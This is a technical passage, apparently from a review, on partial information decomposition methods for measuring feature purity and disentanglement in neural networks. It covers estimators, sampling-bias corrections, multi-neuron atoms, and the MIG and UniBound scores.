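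Ehrlich and colleagues instead allowed each analysed neuron only four or eight activation levels, during training as well as analysis. Later layers receive only these levels, so the mutual information is finite and describes what the network passes on. With eight levels, their networks correctly classified 95.1% of handwritten digits and 68.9% of small photographs in test data. But the results apply to specially trained networks, so they aren't evidence about a language model trained without such levels.

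Binning afterwards is legitimate if we want to know about the binned variable. For example, if we ask whether a sparse-autoencoder unit is active, F has two values by definition. But we shouldn't present the answer as a result about the full activation.

### Estimators for discrete and Gaussian data

If F, A and B each have few values, we can count how often each combination occurs and put the frequencies into the formulas, which is called plug-in estimation. This is enough to compute I_min, MMI and shared exclusions. BROJA also requires a search through the distributions that have the same joint frequencies for F–A and F–B as the data. The problem is convex, so any local minimum the search finds is also a global minimum.

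The amount of computation depends on the size of the table. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, note that this kind of solver works only for small, discrete sources. The table for an eight-level feature and two ten-valued factors has 800 cells. If B stands for three ten-valued factors together, as the conditional test may require, the table has 80,000 cells.

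*Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) first compresses a group of discrete sources into a smaller variable. On synthetic data, its most accurate method for small groups had an average synergy error of 0.0008 bits with three compressed sources and 0.0056 bits with five. Many of the true synergies were around 0.1 bits, so these errors are relatively small.

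Gaussian methods need only a covariance matrix, which makes them practical for continuous variables with many dimensions. For a single neuron, BROJA is the same as MMI, but for a group of neurons it must be found by a search. Zhao and colleagues' method, Thin-PID, adjusts the correlation between the noise in the two sources until the joint information is lowest. They also proved that if each source is jointly Gaussian with the target, searching only Gaussian distributions is enough. An older method, Tilde-PID, had assumed this without proof. In tests with known answers, Thin-PID's error was below 10⁻¹², compared with more than 10⁻⁸ for Tilde-PID, and it ran over ten times as fast when both sources had more than 100 dimensions.

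The formula in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* removes the search and gives a further speedup of more than 100 times in high dimensions. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) provides formulas for more than two sources and tests them on five sources.

Gaussian methods are now limited less by speed than by their reliance on covariances, which capture only linear relationships. For exclusive-or, every covariance between F and the factors is zero, so a Gaussian method estimates zero information when the true value is one bit. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, warn that with discrete stimuli and spike counts, Gaussian estimates can show synergy or redundancy that clearly isn't there. This warning is relevant to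 interpretability research because labels such as shape and topic are also discrete.

### Nearest neighbours and neural networks

For continuous variables that aren't Gaussian, one can estimate probabilities from the distances between data points. The standard method for mutual information, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, starts by finding the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, using all the variables together. It then counts how many points lie within that distance when we look at F alone, and how many when we look at the source alone. If F and the source are strongly related, the points that are close in one variable are mostly close in the other as well, and both counts are low. The estimate is

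I(F;A) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_F) + ψ(n_A)],

where n_F and n_A are the two counts and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. (This gives the answer in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.)

Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, adapted this nearest-neighbour method to estimate redundancy. In their version, a neighbour must be close in F and in at least one of the sources, whereas the ordinary method requires it to be close in F and in both sources. They recommend a k of 2, 3 or 4, and show that the estimates converge to the correct values on simple examples, though more slowly when the amount of information or the number of dimensions is large.

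An unusual weakness of this estimator is that the redundancy changes if we measure one factor in centimetres instead of metres, even with infinite data, because the method compares closeness in A with closeness in B. The 2024 paper suggests ways of putting the factors on a common scale first, but the researcher must choose one. The paper also leaves an estimator for mixtures of discrete and continuous variables to future work, so the method doesn't cover the most common case in interpretability, a continuous activation with discrete labels.

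The shared-exclusions measure gives even worse results for pure features when the variables are continuous. In one of the paper's examples, F is a copy of A with a little noise, and B is irrelevant. Of the 6.64 bits of information, the measure assigns 5.53 bits to synergy, and it assigns −5.53 bits uniquely to B. These two terms still cancel in the conditional test.

Neural estimators can handle larger datasets. BATCH uses neural networks to represent the distribution that BROJA searches for. Flow-PID, also by Zhao and colleagues, trains a normalising flow, a reversible neural network, for each variable so that each source and the target are approximately jointly Gaussian. It then applies Thin-PID. In principle, the flows don't change the mutual information or the BROJA atoms, because they are reversible.

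To test this, Zhao and colleagues distorted Gaussian data with known atoms. These are the results when both sources and the target had two dimensions:

| | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Flow-PID | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Tilde-PID | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

Flow-PID ranks the atoms correctly but underestimates all of them. Tilde-PID, which assumes that the distorted data are Gaussian, attributes more unique information to the wrong source. In another test, the target was a discrete label and all 0.56 units of information were synergy. Flow-PID estimated 0.30 units of synergy and 0.12 of redundancy, while BATCH estimated 0.15 units of synergy and 0.11 of redundancy.

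Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-PID is biased when the transformed variables aren't close to Gaussian, that its errors can grow with complicated data or few samples, and that nobody knows the right answers for real datasets. But we sometimes know an upper limit. One of their datasets labels remarks as sarcastic or not. A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, yet Flow-PID's atoms for audio and text add up to 1.88 bits. Sparse-autoencoder units are also a problem, because the theorem behind Flow-PID requires continuous variables, and no reversible function can make a unit that is exactly zero on 99% of inputs look Gaussian.

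### Why small samples look synergistic

Suppose an 8-level feature has nothing to do with two ten-valued factors. In any finite sample, some activation levels will still happen to occur more often with some labels, and plug-in estimation counts this as information. If all combinations are possible, the average amount of false information is roughly

bias = (K_F − 1)(K_S − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where K_F and K_S are the numbers of values that the feature and the source can take, and N is the number of independent samples. This is the leading term of the kind of correction that Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, worked out. Counting underestimates entropy, and it does so most for the joint entropy of F and the source, which has the most possible values. Mutual information subtracts that joint entropy, so it comes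 out too high.

With 1,000 samples, each factor alone appears to provide

7 × 9 / (2,000 × 0.693) = 0.045 bits.

Together the factors have 100 combinations, so they appear to provide

7 × 99 / (2,000 × 0.693) = 0.50 bits.

The estimate of I(F;B|A) is therefore about 0.45 bits, and B's share is 91%. A feature that encodes neither factor looks thoroughly mixed. The synergy is 0.50 − 0.045 − 0.045 + R, or 0.41 bits plus the redundancy, which can't exceed 0.045. Synergy thus receives between 82% and 91% of the false information. (There is only about one sample per cell here, so the formula is a rough guide.)

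In *Finite-sampling bias correction for discrete Partial Information Decomposition*, Koçillari, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern using simulated pairs of neurons as the sources. The bias in synergy grew with the square of the number of response levels per neuron, the bias in unique information grew linearly with that number, and redundancy was almost unbiased.

A noiseless pure feature doesn't have this problem. If A determines F exactly, F never varies among inputs with the same A, so the estimate of I(F;B|A) is zero in any sample. But most features also vary for reasons not on the list of factors, and a small sample makes them look more mixed than they are.

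Gaussian methods estimate fewer quantities, so they have less of this bias for a single neuron. With two unrelated one-dimensional factors and 1,000 samples, the false joint information is about 0.0014 bits. But this false information grows with the number of dimensions. Lorenz and colleagues found that Gaussian estimates also inflate synergy much more than redundancy.

### Correcting the bias

*Multivariate information theoretic methods for the analysis of neural network function* (Lorenz, 2025) tested three corrections for discrete data. Quadratic extrapolation repeats the calculation with half and a quarter of the samples, fits a curve to the results, and extends it to an infinite sample. Shuffle subtraction randomly reassigns the target values to destroy any real information, then subtracts any information the estimator still measures from the original estimate. The third correction combines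 the two.

In simulations with four stimuli and four response levels per neuron, uncorrected synergy estimates became accurate only at about 512 to 1,024 trials per stimulus. Extrapolation reduced this to between 64 and 128 trials, or four to eight samples per cell of the full table. At the same number of samples per cell, our 800-cell table would need 3,200 to 6,400 samples with extrapolation and at least 25,600 without it, and more if some cells are rare.

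Extrapolation tends to leave a little upward bias. Shuffle subtraction usually removes too much, because shuffled data spread over more combinations than real data and so have more bias. Its result is therefore useful as a lower bound, and any synergy that remains probably isn't a sampling artefact.

Lorenz then applied the corrections to 53,117 pairs of neurons from three areas of the mouse brain. In the hippocampus, the uncorrected synergy was 211% higher than the corrected synergy. In the auditory cortex, synergy and redundancy did not differ significantly before correction, but all three corrections gave more redundancy than synergy. In the third area, redundancy was higher than synergy with or without correction. The two corrections that use extrapolation agreed on synergy to within 3%, which is reassuring, but they could share an error, and nobody knows the true values for these neurons.

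Lorenz rejected an earlier correction that assumes the non-synergistic atoms together are as biased as the joint information. Since most of the bias is in the synergy, that method subtracts too much from the total of the other atoms and so overestimates synergy. Lorenz and colleagues have since extended the work to Gaussian estimates and to recordings from monkeys and humans.

The conditional test needs only mutual informations, and older methods can correct these for sampling bias. *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* (Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues, 2007) compared several of these methods on neural responses. The combination it recommended was unbiased even when there were only as many trials per stimulus as there were possible responses.

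### Controls, null models and confidence intervals

The right shuffled control depends on what we are testing. Shuffling F across all inputs tests whether F has any information about the factors. For the conditional test, we should again shuffle B only among inputs with the same A, because even a pure feature could differ from a fully shuffled control. A researcher who tests 4,096 pure units at the 5% level should expect about 200 of them to fail by chance.

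Neighbouring words in a text are not independent samples. If the topic is the same throughout each paragraph, 100,000 words from 1,000 paragraphs provide only 1,000 independent topic labels. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends shuffling time series in blocks. For text, this would mean keeping each paragraph intact. The paper also recommends building a separate control for each model or layer being compared, because differences in the sources' entropy can be mistaken for differences in synergy.

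Even accurate estimates can be misleading when features carry different total amounts of information. In the earlier Gaussian example, reducing the noise in a weighted sum raised synergy from 39% to 67% of the total, although the weights stayed the same. One way to allow for this is to hold the total fixed. Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, compared simulated systems after rescaling them all to have the same mutual information between past and future. We can't rescale a recorded neuron, but we can generate many random distributions with the same total information, decompose them all, and see how unusual the neuron's synergy is among them. The result depends on the kind of distribution we generate, so a paper should state which kind it used.

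Bias correction doesn't remove random error, so estimates also need confidence intervals. The usual bootstrap samples the data with replacement, and the resulting duplicates add bias to plug-in estimates. They also break nearest-neighbour methods, because the distance between two copies is zero. Repeated subsampling without replacement is safer, as long as the researcher draws whole paragraphs, applies the bias correction to each subsample, and allows for the smaller sample size. The resulting intervals don't include uncertainty about the bins or the noise level, so it helps to repeat the analysis with several choices of each.

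### Features that rarely fire

Many sparse-autoencoder units are active on fewer than one input in a thousand. Suppose we record only whether such a unit is active, and again use two ten-valued factors. The false information is small in bits, but so is the unit's entropy. The table gives the sample size at which the false joint information falls to 1% of that entropy, according to the first-order formula.

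| Unit is active on | Entropy of F (bits) | Inputs needed | Activations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.081 | 88,000 | 880 |
| 0.1% of inputs | 0.011 | 626,000 | 630 |
| 0.01% of inputs | 0.0015 | 4.8 million | 480 |

The number of activations needed varies much less than the number of inputs needed, so a paper that reports only the number of inputs omits the more useful figure. Dividing the activations into seven levels of strength would multiply the false information by seven. Treating the unit as simply on or off is a sensible first step, followed by a separate analysis of strength among the inputs that activate it. Mutual information allows this two-step approach, but most redundancy measures don't.

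A rare second meaning may also be missing from the sample. If 1% of a unit's activations have a second meaning, a sample of 100 activations has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A sample of about 300 reduces that chance to 5%.

Running a model on millions of inputs is often practical, but labelling them all may not be. A researcher can instead label every input that activates the unit and a random 1% of the silent ones, then count each sampled silent input 100 times. Without this weighting, the unit would seem to fire far more often than it does, and all the atoms would change. The silent sample must still be large enough to estimate how common each combination of labels is.

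## More than two variables: how many neurons a piece of information needs

All the decompositions so far have had two sources. Two are often enough, because B can stand for every factor except A. But a layer has many neurons, and with three or more sources, some information is not simply redundant, unique or synergistic.

### Eighteen atoms for three sources

Some information might be available from source 3 alone or from sources 1 and 2 together, but not from source 1 or source 2 alone. For example, suppose the target is a fair bit, neuron 3 copies it, neuron 1 is an independent random bit, and neuron 2 is the exclusive-or of neuron 1 and the target. Neurons 1 and 2 hold the target bit synergistically, and the pair is redundant with neuron 3. Ehrlich and colleagues write this atom as {3}{1,2}, listing the smallest groups of sources that provide the information.

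*Bits and Pieces* (2020) defines every atom by the groups of sources that give access to it. Adding a source to a group can never take access away, and all the sources together give access to every atom. With three sources, these rules allow 18 patterns of access.

| The information is available from | Number of atoms | Fewest sources needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one source | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two sources, but not the third | 3 | 1 |
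| One source, or the other two together | 3 | 1 |
| One source only | 3 | 1 |
| Any two sources together | 1 | 2 |
| Either of two pairs, but not the third pair | 3 | 2 |
| One pair only | 3 | 2 |
| All three sources together | 1 | 3 |

Two sources give 4 atoms, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579, and six give over 7.8 million. There are far fewer mutual informations, only 3 for two sources and 31 for five, but a redundancy measure still determines all the atoms. *Bits and Pieces* arranges the atoms in a lattice, with information available from any one source at the bottom and information that needs every source at the top. The redundancy at each position is the sum of the atom there and all the atoms below it. This gives one equation per atom, and we can solve the equations from the bottom up.

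Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024), in *The Fast Möbius Transform*, report that standard software could compute a partial information decomposition for only three sources in practice. They found a formula for the coefficients that the decomposition needs. Computing the coefficients for five sources took less than an hour on a laptop, and other researchers can reuse them. With these coefficients, they calculated all 7,579 atoms for a set of five brain rhythms in under a minute. For six sources, the coefficients alone would probably take up over 400 GB.

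The number of atoms for the brain rhythms, 7,579, is less impressive than it sounds, because Jansma and colleagues used MMI, which allows at most 31 of them to be positive. If we sort the 31 mutual informations by size, each step from one value to the next is one MMI atom, and all other atoms are zero.

### Representational complexity

Nobody can interpret thousands of atoms one by one, so Ehrlich and colleagues condense them into a single number. Their target is the class label, T, and their sources are the neurons of one layer. For each atom they find m, the fewest neurons that provide it (the last column of the table), and then average m over the atoms, weighted by size:

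C = Σ (m × atom) / I(T; all neurons)

The representational complexity, C, is the average number of neurons one has to observe at once to get a piece of information about the label. The atom {3}{1,2} has m = 1, because neuron 3 alone is enough.

Ehrlich and colleagues calculated C for some simple codes. In a one-hot code, each class has its own neuron, which is on only for that class. C is then 1, however many classes there are. If four classes are numbered in binary, and two neurons store each of the two digits, C is 1.21. If four neurons store the four binary digits of 16 classes, C is 1.67. The last two codes use neurons with eight activation levels and a label that depends on whether an odd number of neurons are above a threshold. C is 1.89 with two such neurons and 2.83 with three, both close to the maximum, which is the number of neurons.

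The one-hot code has a C of 1 because, for each input, some neuron identifies the class. But an observer has to know which neuron that is. With 16 equally likely classes, a neuron chosen in advance provides only 0.34 of the 4 bits, because it is usually off.

C also depends on the redundancy measure. With two neurons, only the synergy has m = 2, so the formula simplifies to C = 1 + S/I(T; both neurons). The synergies calculated earlier for pairs of bits then give these values:

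| Two on-off neurons | C, BROJA | C, I_min | C, shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stores one of the label's two bits | 1 | 1.5 | 1.21 |
| One copies a one-bit label, the other ignores it | 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| The label is their exclusive-or | 2 | 2 | 1.42 |

Ehrlich and colleagues used the shared-exclusions measure, which can be positive for synergy even when one source is irrelevant, so the last two rows have the same C. If the neuron whose activity doesn't depend on the label has eight equally likely activity levels, C is 1.83, almost as high as for the two-neuron parity code.

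### Complexity in trained classifiers

The experiments by Ehrlich and colleagues are early results from very small layers. Their MNIST network, one of those described earlier whose activations have only a few levels, classified handwritten digits. It had three successive layers of five neurons each, small enough for a full decomposition. Over 20 runs, it averaged 99.9% accuracy on the training images. C fell during training and was lower in later layers.

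The experiment on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, used a convolutional network with two five-neuron layers near the end. The network also averaged 99.9% accuracy in training over 10 runs, though it did much worse on new photographs. C stayed roughly level for the first ten passes through the training data and then fell close to 1. It was again lower in the later layer.

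The networks had one-hot outputs, so the hidden layers might just have been approaching the output's code. To check this, Ehrlich and colleagues trained other digit classifiers with binary outputs, whose code has a C of 1.46. C in the hidden layers rose briefly and then fell below 1.46, so the output code can't be the whole explanation. But a neuron that carries no information about the label can raise C under shared exclusions, so part of the fall could come from uninformative neurons becoming informative. An alternative score by Reing and colleagues, built from ordinary conditional entropies, fell only early in training and showed no consistent order across the layers.

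Researchers have since used the same ideas in other ways. *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024) builds training goals for individual neurons from the three-source atoms, with a neuron's feedforward, context and lateral inputs as the sources. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, return to digit classifiers and point out an ambiguity in C. A value of 1 can mean that the information is in exactly one neuron or that many neurons each have a copy. They distinguish these cases with two averages:

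r̄ = Σ I(T; neuron i) / I(T; all neurons)

v̄ = Σ I(T; neuron i | all other neurons) / I(T; all neurons)

The degree of redundancy, r̄, is the average number of single neurons that provide a piece of information. The degree of vulnerability, v̄, is the average number of neurons whose individual removal would lose that information. If only one of five neurons contains the label, both averages are 1. If all five contain it, r̄ is 5 and v̄ is 0. Computing these averages doesn't require a redundancy measure, and the number of terms grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

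In ten runs of a similar digit classifier, r̄ ended higher in the two later five-neuron layers than in the first, and v̄ fell during training in every layer. Information about the label had therefore spread to several neurons instead of being held by one. This supports part of the earlier finding without relying on shared exclusions. Gutknecht and colleagues also switched off neurons one at a time and found that a neuron's own term in v̄ had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the resulting loss of accuracy.

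### A complexity of 1 doesn't make a neuron pure

Suppose every neuron in a layer has ten activation levels, one for each digit. Any single neuron is enough to identify the label, so C is 1. C is also 1 in a one-hot layer, where each neuron responds to only one digit, so C doesn't distinguish the two layers. Because C concerns only the label, it also can't show whether a neuron encodes something else, such as the thickness of the pen strokes.

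A high C doesn't imply that neurons are mixed either. Suppose one neuron copies A and another copies B, where A and B are independent fair bits, and the label is A XOR B. With BROJA or I_min, C is 2, the highest possible value for two neurons, even though each neuron is perfectly pure with respect to A and B.

### Shortcuts for larger layers

Ehrlich and colleagues advise against estimating C for a larger layer from a random subset of its neurons, because the result can be too high or too low. If the label is the parity of six independent bits, one in each of six neurons, any five of those neurons provide no information about it. A subset may also include two neurons that hold a bit synergistically but miss a third that has a plain copy. When the team tried the method on a ten-neuron layer, with 26 random choices of five neurons in each of 20 runs, C again fell during training but varied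 a lot between choices.

Grouping neurons is safer. If we combine every d neurons into one larger source, Ehrlich and colleagues proved that

C(groups) ≤ C(neurons) ≤ d × C(groups).

With neurons in groups of d, the true value of C lies between the grouped value and d times that value. If m neurons are enough to provide some information, they belong to at most m groups, and if m groups are enough, they contain dm neurons. When Ehrlich and colleagues put the ten neurons into five pairs, C fell during training much as it had in the smaller layers. With 100 neurons in five groups, however, a grouped value of 1.2 would allow a true value anywhere from 1.2 to 24. The proof also assumes that no atom is negative, which the shared-exclusions measure doesn't guarantee.

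One can also decompose every pair or triplet of neurons and average the results. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* lists this among the practical options, and researchers have used the pairwise version on attention heads. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triplets. The pairwise version detects only synergy between two neurons, so it can't detect the parity of three independent bits. Like random subsets, it also misses copies of the information in neurons outside the pair.

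O-information avoids atoms altogether. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information*, define it for n variables as

Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [H(X_i) − H(all except X_i)].

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For three variables, it equals the interaction information, R − S, so redundancy and synergy can still cancel. Ω also doesn't treat any variable as the target. If three factors are copies of one fair bit and F is unrelated noise, Ω is +1 bit, all of it from the factors.

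O-information takes little enough computation to use on many groups of neurons. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* found mostly redundancy in a classifier's first layer and mostly synergy in its last. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) searched for the most synergistic and most redundant groups of up to ten neurons, to study networks that generalise long after they have memorised their training data.

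A negative O-information is weak evidence on its own, though. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (*Statistical Dark Matter*, 2026) proved that the average O-information of randomly chosen distributions falls without limit as the number of variables grows. Among random Gaussian systems of eight variables, fewer than one in a thousand had a positive value. Nobody knows whether synergy dominates to the same extent in real systems, but studies of large groups need a random baseline to show that the synergy comes from training.

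### One feature and a long list of factors

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) criticises O-information (Ω) for not showing whether a particular feature interacts synergistically or redundantly. Ω is also a poor purity test because, as Liardi and colleagues show, it is never positive when the factors are independent and F is a function of them, and it can be zero for both pure and mixed features. The averages r̄ and v̄ have a similar problem when F is the target and the factors are the sources. In this table, A and B are again independent fair bits, and the share is the fraction of the information that A doesn't provide.

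| Feature F | Ω | r̄ | v̄ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| (A, B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A + B | −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 67% |
| A xor B | −1 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

Only the share distinguishes the pure feature from the one that records two factors side by side. Gutknecht and colleagues give another example of a mixture that can't be detected from the averages. Their target consists of a bit that two sources both copy, plus the exclusive-or of two other sources, and r̄ and v̄ are again both 1.

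Grouping therefore suits this problem best, and the conditional test already groups all the factors except A. The loose bounds don't matter here, because we only want to know whether anything besides A contributes, not how many factors it takes. If F fails the test, the separate terms of v̄, one for each factor, help show why. For (A, B) they are 0.5 and 0.5, whereas for the pure feature they are 1 and 0. If two factors on the list are copies of each other, both of their terms are zero even if F encodes them, so near-duplicates should share one entry.

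The remaining difficulty is the amount of data needed. Gutknecht and colleagues note that the difficulty of estimating each quantity is separate from the number of quantities. Twenty yes-or-no factors have over a million combinations. With a million inputs and an on-off feature, the bias formula from earlier gives about 0.76 bits of false information, even though the feature's entropy is at most 1 bit. Dropping every factor that looks uninformative on its own would shorten the list, but it would also discard both factors in an exclusive-or.

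## Image models with known factors: the UniBound score

When a program draws the pictures, its settings are the factors, so the labels are already known. Tokui and Sato used two such datasets to study variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns each picture into a probability distribution over a few numbers called latent variables, and a decoder, which is trained to redraw the picture from numbers sampled from that distribution. Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalises distributions that differ from a fixed, simple one, usually independent normal variables.

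The sampling makes every latent noisy, so the latent's information about a continuous factor is finite, unlike in a deterministic network. The target here is the factor, not the latent.

### From the mutual information gap to UniBound

The usual score at the time was the mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, had proposed. For each factor A, let F₁ be the latent with the most information about A, and F₂ the runner-up. Then

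MIG = average over factors of [I(A;F₁) − I(A;F₂)] / H(A).

Dividing by H(A) keeps the score between 0 and 1 if the factors are discrete. Chen and colleagues subtract the information from the second most informative latent for two reasons. First, if the latents are a rotated mixture of the factors, several of them will be informative about each factor, and the gap will be small. Second, if one latent already represents a factor reliably, it is unnecessary for the others to represent it too.

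In terms of atoms, the redundancy between F₁ and F₂ cancels, so the gap equals the unique information of F₁ minus that of F₂. The gap is therefore at most the unique information of F₁, but it doesn't account for what the other latents provide jointly.

Suppose A has 16 equally likely values, or 4 bits, and F₁ copies it. Four other latents each hold one of A's binary digits. The second most informative latent provides 1 bit about A, so the MIG score is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, although the four latents together contain a complete second copy of A. If A had 20 binary digits, each held by a separate latent, the score would be 0.95. The score rises as the second copy is spread over more latents.

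UniBound subtracts the information in all the other latents together:

UniBound = average over factors of max over F of [I(A;F) − I(A;all other latents)]₊ / H(A).

The plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. In the example, UniBound is (4 − 4)/4 = 0. The difference in the brackets is the earlier lower bound on F's unique information, so the bound holds for every PID without negative atoms.

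A UniBound of zero doesn't prove that latents duplicate information. If A consists of two independent bits and two latents each encode a different one, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, even though each latent has one bit of unique information under BROJA.

### Adding entanglement in controlled doses

To check that UniBound responds to entanglement, Tokui and Sato started with good representations and spoiled them by known amounts. Let z be the list of L original latents. Their redundancy attack leaves z alone and appends L new latents,

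αUz + ε,

where ε is standard normal noise, α is the strength of the attack, and U is a matrix that mixes the latents without losing information. With their choice of U, each new latent is one of the old ones minus 2/L times the sum of them all, scaled by α and with noise added. At α = 0 the new latents are pure noise.

The synergy attack adds αUε to the original latents and appends ε. With all the latents, one can subtract the noise and recover z exactly, but a single corrupted latent is of little use.

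Tokui and Sato worked out the scores exactly for a toy model with five independent, normally distributed factors of variance 1. Each of five latents copies one factor with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Under the redundancy attack,

MIG = log(101 × (1 + 0.65α²)/(1 + 1.01α²)) / log(2πe)

UniBound = log(101 × (1 + 0.01α²)/(1 + 1.01α²)) / log(2πe).

| Strength, α | MIG | UniBound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
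| 1 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| Without limit | 1.47 | 0 |

Both scores start at log 101 / log(2πe). As the attack gets stronger, MIG levels off at log 65 / log(2πe), 10% lower, while UniBound falls to zero. Each original latent carries 3.33 bits of information about its factor. Under a very strong attack, the best of the new latents carries 0.32 bits about that factor and the other four carry 0.12 bits each, but the five together carry 3.33 bits. UniBound reaches zero because it subtracts this joint information from the original latent's 3.33 bits, while MIG subtracts only the best new latent's 0.32 bits.

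Both scores handle the synergy attack, because the noise ruins the latents individually. At α = 1 each falls from 1.63 to 0.24.

The scores exceed 1 because the entropy of a continuous factor isn't an upper limit on the information about it. That entropy also depends on the units. Rescaling the factors to a standard deviation of about 0.24 would make their entropy zero and leave both scores undefined. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) also warns that MIG's normalisation can be unstable for continuous variables. It recommends a score that matches latents to factors and adds up their mutual information without dividing by an entropy.

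### Four kinds of autoencoder

The first dataset, dSprites, has 737,280 black-and-white images with five factors: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. It has one image for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions, so the factors are independent. The second, 3DShapes, has 480,000 colour images with six factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation.

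Tokui and Sato compared four models. β-VAE puts extra weight on the whole training penalty. Chen and colleagues showed that this penalty has three parts. One is the total correlation, which is the sum of the latents' separate entropies minus their joint entropy and is zero only if the latents are independent. Chen and colleagues' model, β-TCVAE, puts extra weight only on the total correlation. FactorVAE has an equivalent objective but estimates the total correlation with an additional network. JointVAE makes one latent categorical and trains the penalty towards a chosen value, called the capacity, instead of zero.

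Every model had six latents. Tokui and Sato trained each model with eight random seeds but kept only the best four runs for each score, so the results come from favourable runs.

UniBound mostly ranked the models as other scores did, with some exceptions. On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than β-VAE but a low UniBound. Its UniBound was low because it tended to encode factors redundantly across several latents, as bounds on the atoms showed. The table gives Tokui and Sato's summary for dSprites.

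| Factor | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | JointVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | flat | redundant | flat | redundant |
| Size | synergistic | redundant | disentangled | redundant |
| Rotation | synergistic | flat | synergistic | redundant |
| Position (both) | synergistic | redundant | disentangled | redundant |

"Disentangled" means that the lower bound on unique information is above the upper bounds on redundancy and synergy, so unique information exceeds both under any non-negative PID. "Redundant" means that both bounds on redundancy are clearly above those on synergy, and "synergistic" means the reverse. Everything else is "flat". Tokui and Sato assigned these labels by looking at plots and ignored the error bars, so the labels of borderline cases could easily change.

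They suspect that FactorVAE's additional network detects dependence between pairs of latents but not within larger groups. This is plausible because β-TCVAE has an equivalent objective and didn't show the same redundancy. They attribute JointVAE's redundancy to its capacity setting, which kept the penalty at about 41 units on dSprites, including 25 units of total correlation. Lower capacities gave less redundancy.

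β-TCVAE's synergistic coding of rotation shows the limits of making latents independent. As Ver Steeg and colleagues point out, two independent bits have zero total correlation but are fully synergistic about their exclusive-or. Penalising total correlation therefore discourages redundancy but can leave synergy untouched. Tokui and Sato add that rotation may be inherently hard to disentangle in dSprites, because the dataset's designers had to choose arbitrarily which way up each shape counts as 0°.

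Finally, they applied the redundancy attack to the best β-VAE and β-TCVAE runs. Two older scores didn't change. MIG fell slightly, by less than it varies between training methods, and UniBound fell sharply.

### A perfect score for a mixed latent

UniBound measures compactness, so we can't use it to determine whether a latent encodes only one factor. If one latent encodes two independent fair bits and the other latents are noise, UniBound is 1 for both bits, but that latent fails the conditional test with a share of 50%.

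The UniBound score can also be zero when every latent is pure. If two latents store the sine and cosine of an angle, as in Ridgeway and Mozer's example, they are equally informative about the angle, so the difference is never positive.

Tokui and Sato were aware of the gap and left the case of several factors in one latent to future work. They expected little mixing because their latents were so simple, and they never saw one latent selected for more than two factors. When a latent was selected for two, the overall score was low anyway. MIG has the same gap. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) lists three artificial representations that violate its definition of modularity but get a MIG of 1.00.

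The remedy is to make the latent the target. Let A be one factor and let B stand for all the others together. The matching score for a latent F is

max over A of [I(F;A) − I(F;B)]₊ / I(F;A,B).

The numerator is now a lower bound on the information about F that is unique to A. The score is 1 for a pure feature when the factors are independent, and 0 for the two bits side by side, for the adding neuron and for exclusive-or. For the earlier noisy Gaussian sum A + 0.5B, it is (0.79 − 0.13)/1.29 = 51%.

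This should be practical to calculate for dSprites. To find the information that the factors other than rotation provide about F, one would compare F's distribution over the whole dataset with its distribution over each set of 40 images that differ only in rotation.

The conditional test is still better because it uses the same three mutual informations but also works when factors are correlated. The fruit feature from earlier is pure, but its matching score is only 0.47 because type and colour agree 90% of the time. The bound is correct, but it applies to unique information, which isn't the same as purity.

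### Later scores for latents and for factors

Later work often scores modularity and compactness separately. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) divide the mutual information between each latent and each factor by the factor's entropy and put the results in a table. For each latent, they divide its largest entry by the sum of its entries. Their modularity score, InfoM, is the average of these fractions over the latents, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their compactness score, InfoC, is calculated the same way, but over the factors. They prefer a fraction to a gap because a gap depends only on the two largest entries.

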